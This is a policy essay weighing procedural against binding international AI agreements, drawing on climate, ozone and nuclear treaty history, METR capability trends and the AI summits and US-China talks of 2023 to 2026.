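The best evidence for the process is that the outlook has improved. Climate Action Tracker estimated in 2015 that current policies would lead to 3.6°C of warming by 2100, and by 2021 it had lowered its estimate to 2.7°C. In *The UN climate process remains indispensable*, published by the think tank Chatham House, Lee (2025) claims a larger drop, from 4–5°C before Paris to around 2.5–3°C, and attributes it to successive rounds of diplomacy.

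Pielke, in *The Paris Delusion*, disputes this. Many older projections assumed that coal use per person would keep rising. That assumption was already failing before Paris, so much of the apparent progress comes from correcting bad forecasts. This criticism weakens Lee's figure most, because forecasts of 4 or 5°C depended heavily on growth in coal. It weakens the Climate Action Tracker's estimate less, because that estimate began lower and follows governments' actual policies, though it also depends on assumptions about technology.

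Data on what economies actually did are more useful than old forecasts. *Did the Paris Climate Agreement Work?* summarises a study by Jitong Jiang and colleagues that breaks a country's carbon emissions into three factors:

emissions = population × GDP per person × carbon intensity

Carbon intensity, the carbon emitted per unit of GDP, is the factor climate policy can most readily change. It fell by about 3 percent a year between 2015 and 2024, compared with 1 percent a year between 1960 and 2015. The pledges implied a fall of about 4 percent a year. Total emissions still rose by almost 1 percent a year because GDP per person grew unusually fast. The team's central forecast of warming by 2100 fell from 2.8°C to 2.4°C, and the chance of more than 3°C fell from 26 to 9 percent.

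Pielke uses nearly the same measure and finds no acceleration. The main reason is probably that he compares the eight years after Paris with the eight years before it, when carbon intensity was already falling faster than its average since 1960. His baseline is better for judging the agreement, because a treaty from 2015 cannot have caused a trend that began in 2007. The two analyses also differ on the recent rate of decline (Pielke puts it at about 2 percent a year), possibly because they measure world output differently. According to its summary, the Jiang study's data are consistent with an effect of Paris but cannot establish one.

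Much of the improvement came from cheaper technology. Canary Media's *Carbon emissions are on a better — but not good — trajectory* credits the falling cost of solar power, wind power and batteries. German subsidies and Chinese factories had started to push solar prices down well before 2015. The Paris Agreement may have sped up the fall by encouraging investors to expect more climate policy, but that contribution is hard to isolate. If the agreement had caused the whole change in the Jiang forecast, it would have prevented 0.4°C of warming. The true figure is probably smaller, though even a tenth of a degree matters a great deal.

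The pattern over time matters more to the dispute about AI than the total. Governments designed the Paris Agreement to grow stricter through new pledges every five years. The early rounds coincided with real improvement, but Climate Action Tracker finds that its outlook has hardly moved since 2021 and that the pledges for 2035 left projected warming unchanged at 2.6°C. Supporters who expect repeated reporting and review to keep raising ambition would have predicted further progress.

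### Uncertainty and the flexible design of Kyoto

Defenders of beginning with procedure argue that governments need room to learn before they commit themselves. In *Rational design in motion*, the political scientist Alexander Thompson (2010) tested a version of this argument on the climate negotiations. Thompson examined how governments bargained to see whether uncertainty was what concerned them, whereas earlier studies had often taken a flexible treaty on an uncertain subject as proof that the uncertainty caused the flexibility.

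The article separates uncertainty that affects everyone from uncertainty that affects particular states. If no government knows how severe warming will be, they all need a way to revise the rules as the science improves. If one government cannot predict its own costs, it needs permission to depart from the rules temporarily, while the rules stay the same for everyone else. A treaty can also fix the target and let states choose the means, which helps with both problems. Kyoto did this by capping several gases together and letting countries trade emission credits.

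Thompson finds that uncertainty explains the Kyoto Protocol's 1997 design well, but not how governments loosened it afterwards. States that wanted to lower their own costs used their bargaining power to win the later flexibility. After the United States left, for example, the others badly needed Russia, Japan and Canada to ratify, and all three obtained generous credits for carbon absorbed by their forests.

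This is only limited support for a procedural start. Governments in 1997 responded to uncertainty by building flexibility into binding caps rather than delaying limits. By 2015 the science was much firmer than in 1992, yet governments chose a looser agreement, less because of scientific uncertainty than because of the American Senate and resistance from developing countries. AI negotiators could try to copy the 1997 design by combining a binding limit with scheduled revisions and a choice of how to meet it. They would find it harder, because a tonne of carbon dioxide is the same everywhere and fairly easy to estimate, while there is no agreed unit for how dangerous a model is.

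### The negotiations in 2026

The United States left the Paris Agreement for the second time on 27 January 2026 (Climate Resource, *One year on*, 2026). That month President Trump also ordered officials to take the country out of the 1992 convention. UNEP had estimated in *Emissions Gap Report 2025, Key Messages* (2025) that leaving Paris would add about 0.1°C to projected warming. An American government can undo in a year what its predecessors took several years to negotiate, and even a purely procedural treaty did not stop the United States from leaving.

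The latest climate conference, COP31 in Antalya, Turkey, ended on 22 November 2026, two days late. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that the EU, the UK and several vulnerable countries rejected the proposed overall agreement, the "Antalya pact", which lacked clear references to curbing fossil fuels or increasing climate finance. The conference adopted many smaller decisions, several of them limited or procedural. *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026), written for an advocacy network of developing countries, blames the EU for insisting on the fossil fuel language when many poorer countries would have accepted the pact. It adds that governments also failed to agree on what national pledges should contain, on the programme for cutting emissions and on reforming how the conference makes decisions. All three items return automatically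 to next year's agenda.

Some of the blocking states in Antalya wanted a stronger text. Consensus therefore protects the least willing governments, but it also lets ambitious ones refuse a weak compromise. It makes any decision difficult when the parties are deeply divided, and after 34 years they are still divided on the central question of how quickly to stop burning coal, oil and gas.

Lee accepts that the process is slow and often ends in weak deals, but gives three reasons to keep it. No other forum includes nearly every country. Dismantling it would throw away institutions that took decades to build. And the convention does not stop smaller groups from going further, as they did with a pledge to cut methane. At Antalya, about 80 countries signed up to an electrification target outside the formal negotiations, which gives some support to this last point. That freedom would help less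 with AI, because a group of countries can make useful cuts in methane without the rest, while an AI cap would need both the United States and China.

Lee also points out that the negotiations survived earlier American withdrawals. Other countries also went on cutting emissions. An AI agreement might survive in the same way, with continued meetings and reports, while the country with the leading developers stayed outside it.

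### Where the analogy with AI holds and where it fails

Climate policy has to change how billions of people drive, heat their homes, grow food and make steel. About twenty large economies account for roughly three-quarters of emissions, but each contains millions of separate sources. Frontier AI is far more concentrated. A cap on the largest training runs would initially apply to perhaps a dozen firms, and two governments could agree on most of it without waiting for a conference of nearly 200 countries. For this reason, moving from procedure to binding limits could take less time for AI than it has for climate.

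The same concentration makes each of the two governments harder to do without than the United States was for Kyoto. Climate negotiators spent much of two decades redesigning their agreements to suit the United States, which then left. AI negotiators would depend even more on its consent.

Climate damage builds up gradually. UNEP estimates that five more years of emissions at the current level add about 0.1°C to peak warming. Each delay does lasting harm, and some thresholds in ice sheets or coral reefs may be impossible to recross, but a cut made in 2035 will still help. Critics of procedural AI agreements fear that one uncontrolled system will do most of the damage before anyone can respond. If they are right, the climate case greatly understates the danger of delay, because governments that took thirteen years to bring their first limits into force, as they did for climate, would have no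 chance to catch up. If AI risks turn out to be mostly smaller harms that accumulate, such as fraud, cyberattacks and lost jobs, the analogy is closer and a late limit would still be worth having.

Limits on AI would also impose immediate costs on fewer people than limits on emissions. In the 1990s, cutting emissions meant more expensive energy for almost everyone, in exchange for benefits that would come decades later and mostly go to other people. A cap on frontier training would take nothing away from people who use today's models, though it would delay whatever medical or economic gains the next ones might bring. Its immediate costs would fall on a small number of companies, their investors and their suppliers, so ordinary voters should find it easier to accept than a petrol tax. But concentrated losses also produce determined lobbying, as Stoddard and colleagues found with fossil fuels,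 and AI companies can tell governments that restraint would hand power to a rival, an argument oil companies could seldom make so directly.

Cheap solar power has since made cutting emissions less expensive, and many governments now build clean energy for their own benefit, whatever other countries do. A government that holds back its own AI developers gets no such benefit from acting alone. It gives up the commercial and military advantages of a stronger model, and is still exposed to the danger if a developer elsewhere builds one.

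## How much time escalation needs and how much AI leaves

The first climate limits entered into force thirteen years after governments adopted the climate convention, and cuts in emissions were still worth making by then. AI negotiators may have less time, and a late limit may achieve much less. An inequality makes the critics' claim about timing easier to test. Limits arrive in time only if

F + N + R + V < L

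where

- F is the time states spend on a first, procedural agreement before they start talks on limits
- N is the time they take to negotiate the limits
- R is the time until enough states have ratified them
- V is any further time they need to get verification working
- L is the time left before limits stop working

Governments that begin with limits save the time that a first, procedural stage would take. But that stage makes up for some of the delay if it shortens later ones, for instance by training inspectors or settling what counts as a single training run.

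### How long each step takes

Three of the best-known agreements on limits took almost the same time to negotiate, but very different times to enter into force. Of the three, SALT I, the 1972 agreement that froze the number of American and Soviet missile launchers, is the most similar to a deal between the United States and China.

| Agreement | Negotiation | From adoption or signature to entry into force | Total |
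|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I | 30 months | 4 months | 34 months |
| Montreal Protocol | 30 months, counted from the Vienna Convention | 15 months | 45 months |
| Kyoto Protocol | 32 months | 86 months | 118 months |

These examples are successes, so they make negotiation look quicker than it usually is. Talks that go on for years without a result, like those on autonomous weapons, have no value for N.

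How long ratification takes depends on how many states must consent and how hard each finds it. SALT I needed only two, and the US Congress approved it by ordinary majorities rather than the two-thirds of the Senate that a treaty needs. The Kyoto Protocol could not take effect until Russia ratified it. A cap agreed between the American and Chinese leaders could move as quickly as SALT I, but one that needed dozens of ratifications could easily be as slow as Kyoto.

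The first, procedural stage took about three years for ozone, from the start of formal talks in 1982, and about four for climate, from the start of talks in 1991 to the conference that decided to seek limits. However, states don't have to finish one stage before they start the next. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol a year before the Vienna Convention entered into force. They could likewise open talks on AI limits soon after signing a procedural treaty, and slow ratification of that treaty would then delay the limits very little.

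Verification added almost no time in these three cases. American satellites could already count Soviet missile silos in 1972, and the ozone and climate protocols relied mainly on national statistics. A cap on AI training is harder to check, and the tools that the Institute for Progress describes are not mature, but engineers can build them while diplomats negotiate. Because the two processes overlap, only the slower one matters, and the condition for governments that begin with limits becomes max(N + R, V) < L. The same reasoning supports an early procedural stage if states use it to build verification tools.

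If governments opened talks on limits in January 2027, a cap would enter into force in late 2029 at the pace of SALT, in autumn 2030 at the pace of the Montreal Protocol, and in late 2036 at the pace of the Kyoto Protocol. Adding a three-year procedural stage that ended before those talks began and saved no time later would push the dates to 2032, 2033 and 2039.

### What thirty months of AI progress amounts to

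The usual measure of progress in AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, is the length of the tasks they can complete. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures length by how long a human expert takes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 percent time horizon as the task length at which the model should succeed half the time. The 80 percent horizon is shorter because the model must succeed 80 percent of the time.

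The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), by 40 scientists whom the UN appointed, cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can do doubled every four to seven months. The 30 months between the Vienna Convention and the Montreal Protocol would hold

30 ÷ 7 = 4.3 to 30 ÷ 4 = 7.5 doublings,

which multiplies task length by about 20 to 180. Over the 45 months until the protocol entered into force, the factor would be roughly 90 to 2,400.

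In May 2026, METR put the 80 percent horizon at 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. If the same trend continued, the horizon would reach 60 to 560 hours thirty months later, or between a week and a half and fourteen weeks of full-time human work. It would grow roughly three- to sixfold even in the ten months between the first two meetings of the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The first was in July 2026 and the next will be in May 2027, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026).

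The trend may not last. The essay *METR Time Horizons* argues that growth will slow from 2026 or 2027. It attributes the recent fast pace to developers spending more on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from scored tasks. They can't keep increasing that spending as quickly once it takes up a large share of their computing budget. METR's update in November 2026 still found exponential improvement in some capabilities.

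Task length is also a poor measure of danger. METR (2026) cautions that a 50 percent horizon of several hours does not mean people can hand over every shorter task to AI, because some work is worth automating only if the system succeeds at least 98 percent of the time. Doubling the horizon also does not double the amount of work AI automates, because a model that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways that take a person longer to fix.

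A model's danger depends on which tasks it can do, who can use it and whether its developer can control it. A system that does month-long accounting projects in a secure facility may be less dangerous than a stolen one that can plan a single afternoon's cyberattack. Danger could also rise far more than task length, for example if a small improvement let a model complete the last step of a biological weapon design. The factor of 20 to 180 shows only that negotiators who began with one generation of AI would finish with a very different one. A limit based on the first generation's abilities or training costs might not fit the later one.

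### When AI does AI research

So far, people have directed most of the research behind these trends. Many critics fear a short takeoff, a rise from roughly human-level to far superhuman AI within months or a few years. This could happen if AI systems help researchers build better systems, which then help even more, so that each advance arrives sooner than the last. But good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and experiments need chips and time however quickly an AI can think of them.

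The time available depends heavily on the balance. Suppose the first advance takes twelve months. Ten advances would then take ten years at a constant pace, 39 months if each takes 30 percent less time than the one before, or 26 years if each takes 20 percent more. A treaty negotiated at the Montreal pace would come too late in the 39-month case and very early in the 26-year case.

Several results from 2026 suggest that AI already speeds up part of this work. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models and gave them eight hours of active working time to make a training script run faster. People using the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what users of Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, or about 1.8 times the speed. The study was a small pilot on a single task with an easily measured result. Newsroom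 America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) relays a report about a heavily redacted METR study, which found that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic.

The Institute for Progress also cites a test in which Anthropic's models worked on an open problem in AI safety and improved performance by 97 percent, while two human researchers with a similar amount of time improved it by 23 percent. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have predicted that AI research will be fully automated by 2028, and a simple METR forecast predicts that 99 percent of its tasks will be automated in 2032. These leaders have a commercial interest in sounding confident, but they also know their unreleased models.

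Other results suggest that models still cannot do important parts of research. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that abilities relevant to AI research are growing quickly and becoming harder to measure. But Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, its staff judged none of the designs useful. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of an employee. A full feedback loop would depend on models having the judgement to choose worthwhile experiments.

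Researchers also disagree about whether overall progress has sped up. According to the Institute for Progress, Anthropic's own benchmarks show its Mythos models above the earlier trend, while Epoch AI's independent benchmarks showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026. The Institute thinks full automation might merely maintain the current trend if data run short or skill at checkable problems does not carry over to messier ones.

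A doubling of research speed would lead to a short takeoff only if the speed kept increasing, and the 2026 evidence covers too short a period to tell whether it will. The measured trends in task length already include whatever help AI has given researchers, so counting that help again would overstate the speed of progress. In the inequality, L could shrink after negotiations have started, and diplomats might get little warning.

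### Forecasts that leave more time

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected a much later date. The panel includes AI experts and "superforecasters", people with exceptional records in forecasting contests. The Institute asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as a commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

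The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100 and, assuming that happens, a 25 percent chance that it happens by 2039 and a 50 percent chance by 2050. The superforecasters' median year was 2047. The expert figures imply a roughly 20 percent chance of AGI by 2039 (0.8 × 0.25). If limits stop working only when AGI arrives, even a treaty that spent three years on procedure and then moved at the Kyoto pace would probably be in time.

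That condition is doubtful because the definition of AGI is so demanding. A system could automate AI research or break into most of the world's computer networks without being cheap or outperforming lawyers and accountants. Forecasts for AGI are therefore a poor guide to when the first irreversible danger might appear.

The panel's shorter forecasts also look slow. Its median expert expected an 80 percent time horizon of 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and Mythos almost reached that, at 3.1 hours, before the survey closed. The median expert gave a model even odds of reaching eight hours by 2030. Eight hours is about 1.4 doublings from 3.1, which would take six to ten months at the rates cited by the UN panel. The trend would reach eight hours around the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

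Forecasters have often underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, while company leaders slightly overestimated it. What leaders expected within six months usually took six to eighteen. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve an unsolved mathematics problem of the stature of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. Todd was more bullish than most, but expected models to score only 32 percent on a hard mathematics test by the end of 2026, and they reached 94 percent by September.

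This record is a reason to move the panel's dates earlier, but not to adopt the companies' dates. Most of Todd's examples are test scores, where AI has improved fastest. Forecasters who expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now were right. One-year forecasts have also been more accurate than Todd's account suggests. Epoch AI found that median forecasts for 2025 were close on most of the benchmarks it checked, including the same mathematics test. The exception was a test of hacking, one of the abilities that worry governments most, where forecasters underestimated AI's score by 20 percentage points.

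In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan give a different reason to expect more time. They expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of human and organisational change will determine how fast society is transformed. This view grew out of *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier Knight First Amendment Institute essay by two of them, which placed AI alongside electricity and the internet. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers firmly rejected the results. They take the possibility of self-improving AI seriously and plan to repeat such tests to get early warning.

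Slow change in organisations leaves more time to deal with harms from widespread use, such as job losses. It offers less protection against a system that escapes its developer, because one company can build such a system even if no hospital or bank has adopted it. Adoption has also sometimes been fast. The United Nations panel notes that the web took about 15 years to reach a billion users, while ChatGPT reached 100 million in two months.

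The argument also applies to governments, which are among the slowest organisations to change. AI might help engineers build verification tools faster, but it can do little to speed up a parliament or overcome a president's reluctance. If slow human institutions delay the dangers of AI, they also delay treaties. Kapoor and colleagues expect capable models to remain widely available, and they want societies to become more resilient to misuse rather than rely on treaties to keep such models scarce.

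Estimates of when AI could reach a dangerous stage run from 2028 to beyond 2050, a much wider range than the difference in time between a fast treaty and a slow one. Even the SALT pace is too slow if automated research arrives in 2028, but almost any route would be fast enough if the threshold is AGI and the expert panel's dates are right.

### How fast governments can move under pressure

The historical averages may be too pessimistic, because governments sometimes act much faster after a shock. A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet authorities said nothing in public until Swedish instruments had detected the fallout two days later. On 26 September, five months after the explosion, governments adopted a convention that obliges states to notify others promptly of nuclear accidents whose effects could cross borders. It entered into force a month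 later.

The notification convention adopted after Chernobyl is procedural, however, so a state can comply with it and still run a dangerous reactor. Governments did not adopt a general treaty on the safety of nuclear power plants until 1994, and that treaty works mainly through national reports and peer review, without penalties. Even the notification convention built on guidelines that the International Atomic Energy Agency had published a year before the accident. An AI accident might produce a reporting treaty within months, but the nuclear example gives little reason to expect a strict limit as quickly.

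The 1963 partial ban on nuclear tests was a real limit. American, British and Soviet negotiators settled the text in Moscow in eleven days that July, and it entered into force in October. They could work that quickly because scientists from both blocs had worked out methods of detecting tests in 1958, and diplomats had argued over drafts ever since. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 then gave the American and Soviet leaders a strong reason to reach an agreement. The ban did not cover underground tests. In 1996 governments adopted a treaty against all nuclear tests, but it is still not in force.

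The 1963 nuclear test ban took almost five years from the first talks. But the last phase was short because most of the work was already done, and defenders of procedure hope preparation on AI will shorten final negotiations in the same way. Critics can reply that the test-ban preparation was always aimed at a ban, and that AI talks without such an aim might prepare nothing useful.

The three nuclear powers had also paused testing without a treaty. They stopped in late 1958 while they negotiated, and the pause lasted until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961. A voluntary limit needs no ratification, so R is zero. It can start the day leaders announce it and end just as suddenly. A similar pause in AI might hold back the most dangerous work while negotiators finished a binding text, but each side would worry that the other was secretly preparing its next model.

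In domestic policy, Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, recently moved from supporting procedure to supporting limits. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* explains why Anthropic first supported laws that only required transparency, including California's Senate Bill 53. In 2023 and 2024 nobody could say exactly what form the dangers would take, so detailed rules might have missed them, while disclosure would supply evidence for stricter laws later. In 2026 Amodei concluded that it was time for stricter laws and called for compulsory outside testing and a government power to block the release of unsafe models.

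Anthropic's position moved from procedure to limits within about a year of the California law. Amodei's main evidence is the hacking ability of the company's own Mythos Preview model, which would have come to light without a disclosure law. This changed only what one company asked for. Amodei writes that Congress can take several years to act and that governments' first steps are already at least a year behind the technology.

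### What makes a limit come too late

How much time AI leaves depends on the limit, because different events defeat different rules. A ban on training models with a certain dangerous ability loses most of its force once someone publishes or steals such a model. Anyone who has the weights, the numbers that training produces, can run or modify the model without repeating the training. The Institute for Progress therefore wants common security standards for weights and a government facility to test them, which would protect the value of a later limit whatever happens in negotiations. A licensing requirement for model releases can't recall a model that people have already downloaded, though it can still block the next release.

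Gains in training efficiency weaken a compute cap more gradually. Scher and colleagues think the search becomes quite difficult for clusters smaller than about 100 H100 chips. Their figures imply that a cluster of that size can perform roughly 3 × 10^24 operations in a year. If a model that governments want to prevent takes 10^27 operations to train today, training would have to become about 320 times more efficient before a group with 100 chips could train it in a year.

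| Yearly gain in training efficiency | Years until 1,000 chips are enough | Years until 100 chips are enough |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.1 | 5.3 |
| 10 times | 1.5 | 2.5 |

At the higher rate, which the Institute for Progress thinks possible, a cap negotiated at the Montreal pace would enter into force more than a year after hidden clusters had become large enough. At the lower rate, it would enter into force while inspectors could still find the necessary hardware, but only just. The calculation assumes that whoever runs the cluster has the latest methods, and that efficiency improves as steadily for very capable models as for ordinary ones. Either assumption could be wrong, which would give governments more time. A limit on research, like the one in the MIRI draft, would also slow efficiency gains, but only once it took effect.

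AI chips are still concentrated in two countries. The United Nations panel reports that the United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China 15 percent. As other countries buy chips or learn to make them, a later agreement would have to include more owners. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that an American and Chinese pause without worldwide enforcement would last perhaps a couple of years before another country caught up. The two governments could therefore act first, but they would have to use that time to bring in other countries.

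A late limit may still be useful. After a dangerous model has leaked, governments can still prevent the training of a worse one, and they can restrict large data centres even if they can't control small clusters. But if they wait, they can no longer be confident that nobody has broken the rules, and that confidence matters most when a single violation could be catastrophic.

### Holding out, starting with procedure, or doing both

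A government can combine these considerations in a small model. Let p be the probability that holding out for limits produces working limits in time, and q the probability that starting with procedure does. Each is a product:

p = (chance that the major powers accept a strict text) × (chance that it arrives in time)

q = (chance that they accept a procedural text) × (chance that they later agree limits) × (chance that those arrive in time)

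Suppose, for illustration, that the major powers have a 10 percent chance of accepting a strict text and a 70 percent chance of accepting a procedural one, and that a procedural agreement has a 30 percent chance of leading to limits. Starting with procedure would then have a 0.7 × 0.3 = 21 percent chance of producing limits, about twice the chance of getting them directly, but they would come later.

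| How much time AI leaves | Chance of being in time: holding out | Chance of being in time: procedure first | p | q | Both, if their chances are independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 50% | 10% | 5% | 2% | 7% |
| Some | 80% | 40% | 8% | 8% | 16% |
| Plenty | 95% | 80% | 10% | 17% | 25% |

With these numbers, starting with procedure is about twice as likely to produce an agreement, so it is the better strategy unless the added delay outweighs that advantage. It is clearly better when there is plenty of time, but much worse when there is little. A short timeline hurts both strategies, but it hurts starting with procedure more because that strategy has an extra stage.

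A government raises q by using the first stage to build chip registers and verification tools, giving few states a veto, and setting in advance a date or triggering event for talks on limits. It lowers q by granting exemptions that later members will defend, or by letting the first stage run on for years. An accident might raise both p and q because it could quickly make a strict text acceptable, but the text and a means of checking compliance would have to be ready.

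The model so far gives a procedural treaty no value of its own. If such a treaty without limits were worth even 5 percent as much as timely limits, procedure first would score 5.5 percent in the first row, slightly above the 5 percent for holding out. When neither strategy is likely to deliver limits, modest benefits such as an emergency line between governments can determine which one scores higher.

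Governments and campaigners can also pursue a procedural treaty and a cap at the same time. If neither effort harms the other, pursuing both is never worse than pursuing either alone. The combined chances in the last column of the table are probably too high, because the same American or Chinese refusal could defeat both efforts. If their failures overlapped completely, the combined chance would be no higher than that of the likelier effort.

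Doing both is no longer always the better choice if the procedural treaty makes a strict one harder to get, as Dimitrov's account of empty institutions implies. Let d be the fraction by which the treaty reduces p. Doing both then beats holding out roughly when q is greater than d × p. If the treaty halves the chance of direct limits, doing both is still clearly better in the middle row, at about 12 percent against 8, but slightly worse in the first row, at 4.5 percent against 5. A government that expects little time must therefore care much more about whether signing relieves public pressure. Nobody has measured d for AI, though the campaigners' response to the declarations of September 2026 suggests that it is below one.

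## Whether AI talks since 2023 have led toward limits

Most evidence on whether soft agreements grow stricter comes from other subjects, such as sulphur, ozone and missiles. Governments' talks on advanced AI since 2023, which have been almost entirely about process, are a more direct test. After each step, governments could agree to something stricter, repeat what they had already agreed, or settle for less.

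### Four summits

The British government held the first AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The EU and twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, acknowledged in a joint declaration that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. Three more summits followed.

| Summit | Main promises | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Governments would study the risks together and keep meeting | Britain and the United States set up institutes to test models, and scientists began an international report on AI safety |
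| Seoul, May 2024 | Sixteen companies would publish safety frameworks and hold back models they could not make safe enough; 27 countries and the EU would work on shared thresholds for severe risk | About a dozen companies had published frameworks by early 2025, but governments agreed no shared thresholds |
| Paris, February 2025 | Governments favoured open, inclusive and sustainable AI | The United States and Britain refused to sign |
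| Delhi, February 2026 | Governments favoured wider access to AI and voluntary cooperation | Switzerland is due to host the next summit in 2027 |

Seoul was stricter than Bletchley. The companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below a threshold. This was a substantive limit, but it was voluntary, and each company chose its own threshold and judged for itself whether it had crossed it. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its framework so that it could relax some safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

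The governments' promise at Seoul mattered more for a future treaty, because a shared definition of severe risk would have given negotiators a basis for a limit. Ministers wanted proposals ready for the Paris summit. By the time it met, Donald Trump had become president, and Vice President J.D. Vance used the summit to warn against excessive regulation. The Paris statement was weaker than Seoul's, and the Delhi statement largely repeated the Paris one with more signatures. The United States did sign in Delhi, but the head of its delegation told the summit that the administration rejected global governance of AI.

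The summits' most lasting product is probably the scientific report. Tanner and colleagues summarise a July 2026 forum where participants discussed the incident-reporting provisions in California's Senate Bill 53, which draw partly on that report. Participants also noted that the report's categories of risk (misuse, malfunction and systemic risk) appear in Chinese AI law. Joint study therefore influenced binding law within about two years of Bletchley. This is the kind of progress that supporters of starting with procedure predict, although the Californian duties are still procedural.

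### The G7 and the United Nations

The G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, published a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers in October 2023. Early in 2025 the OECD, an economic organisation of mostly rich countries, opened a framework for companies to report how they were following the code. This was a modest improvement, because outsiders could now compare what companies had promised with what they said they were doing. But companies choose whether to report, and nobody penalises those that don't.

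Ministers updated the framework in May 2026, but Tanner and colleagues note that the leaders' texts from the next month's G7 summit in Évian, France, did not refer to it. The leaders did adopt commitments on protecting children, including safety by design and coordinated measures against AI-generated sexual abuse material. As with blinding lasers, governments went furthest where none had to give up a strategic advantage.

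In 2025 the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which has a three-year remit, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for all 193 member states that the panel is meant to inform. The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 and has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027. Unless the General Assembly extends that mandate, the panel will outlast the Dialogue.

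Neither body can adopt a limit. The panel's co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, declined even to recommend policies because they said this would politicise the evidence. That is a reasonable way to protect a new scientific body, but it means any push for limits has to come from governments. In the consultations before Geneva, which drew over 1,500 written submissions, governments were the only group to rank building countries' capacity to use and govern AI first. Most other groups put safety first. The United States sent working-level officials, who spoke mainly about adoption and growth.

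The panel also supplied one of the critics' main arguments. It warned in its first report that policymakers need scientific evidence to govern AI, but that it may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear.

The UN process has completed only one round, so it is too early to call it a repeat or a retreat. Several participants in the July forum saw Geneva as the first real chance for poorer countries to shape AI governance, while others found the discussion abstract and the path forward unclear. They doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much of substance in September without American and Chinese cooperation on specific issues.

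China and the United States have each been building groups of countries. Twenty-nine countries, none of them Western, have signed an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in 2025. Some forum participants saw it as mostly for show, without clear commitments. At a summit in Washington in June 2026, the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement favouring a pro-growth approach to AI. This division resembles the split that Villalobos and Maas feared, except that neither group has offered even light rules on frontier models.

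### The American and Chinese dialogue

A limit on frontier AI depends more on a deal between the United States and China than on any of these forums, and the two governments started talking late. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to hold talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva in May 2024. In November 2024 the two leaders affirmed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The talks did not become a regular dialogue.

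After Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, the US and China were reportedly set to hold AI talks in September, which would be the first between the two governments under the Trump administration (Washington Examiner, *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*, 2026). Former American officials argued that talks would serve US security whatever they led to, because Washington would learn about China's advances and weaknesses (Chow, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, 2026). That is a good reason to attend, but it also gives each side a reason to say little, to avoid revealing its own advances and weaknesses.

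The first session of the US-China AI dialogue took place in September, during the eighth round of trade consultations. A spokesperson for China's commerce ministry, quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), placed the dialogue under the trade consultation mechanism. This arrangement may keep the talks going, because trade officials meet often and have concessions to exchange. It also ties AI safety to disputes over tariffs, minerals and chips.

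Expectations for the leaders' summit in Washington later that month were low. Trump said beforehand that AI would be a big topic but that "I want to leave it exactly where it is", and added that China took the same position, as Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) relays from Bloomberg. The summit ended without a formal AI agreement. Hours later, each government published its own account of what they had settled:

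- a dialogue to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI, with another exchange in November
- a channel for communicating about AI incidents

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the two official wordings, which match closely except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, while the Chinese government still calls it AI. The White House also presented the new name as agreed by both sides. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs. But Wang Zichen, of a think tank in Beijing, saw the emphasis on working-level contacts as an effort to make stability between the two countries more durable.

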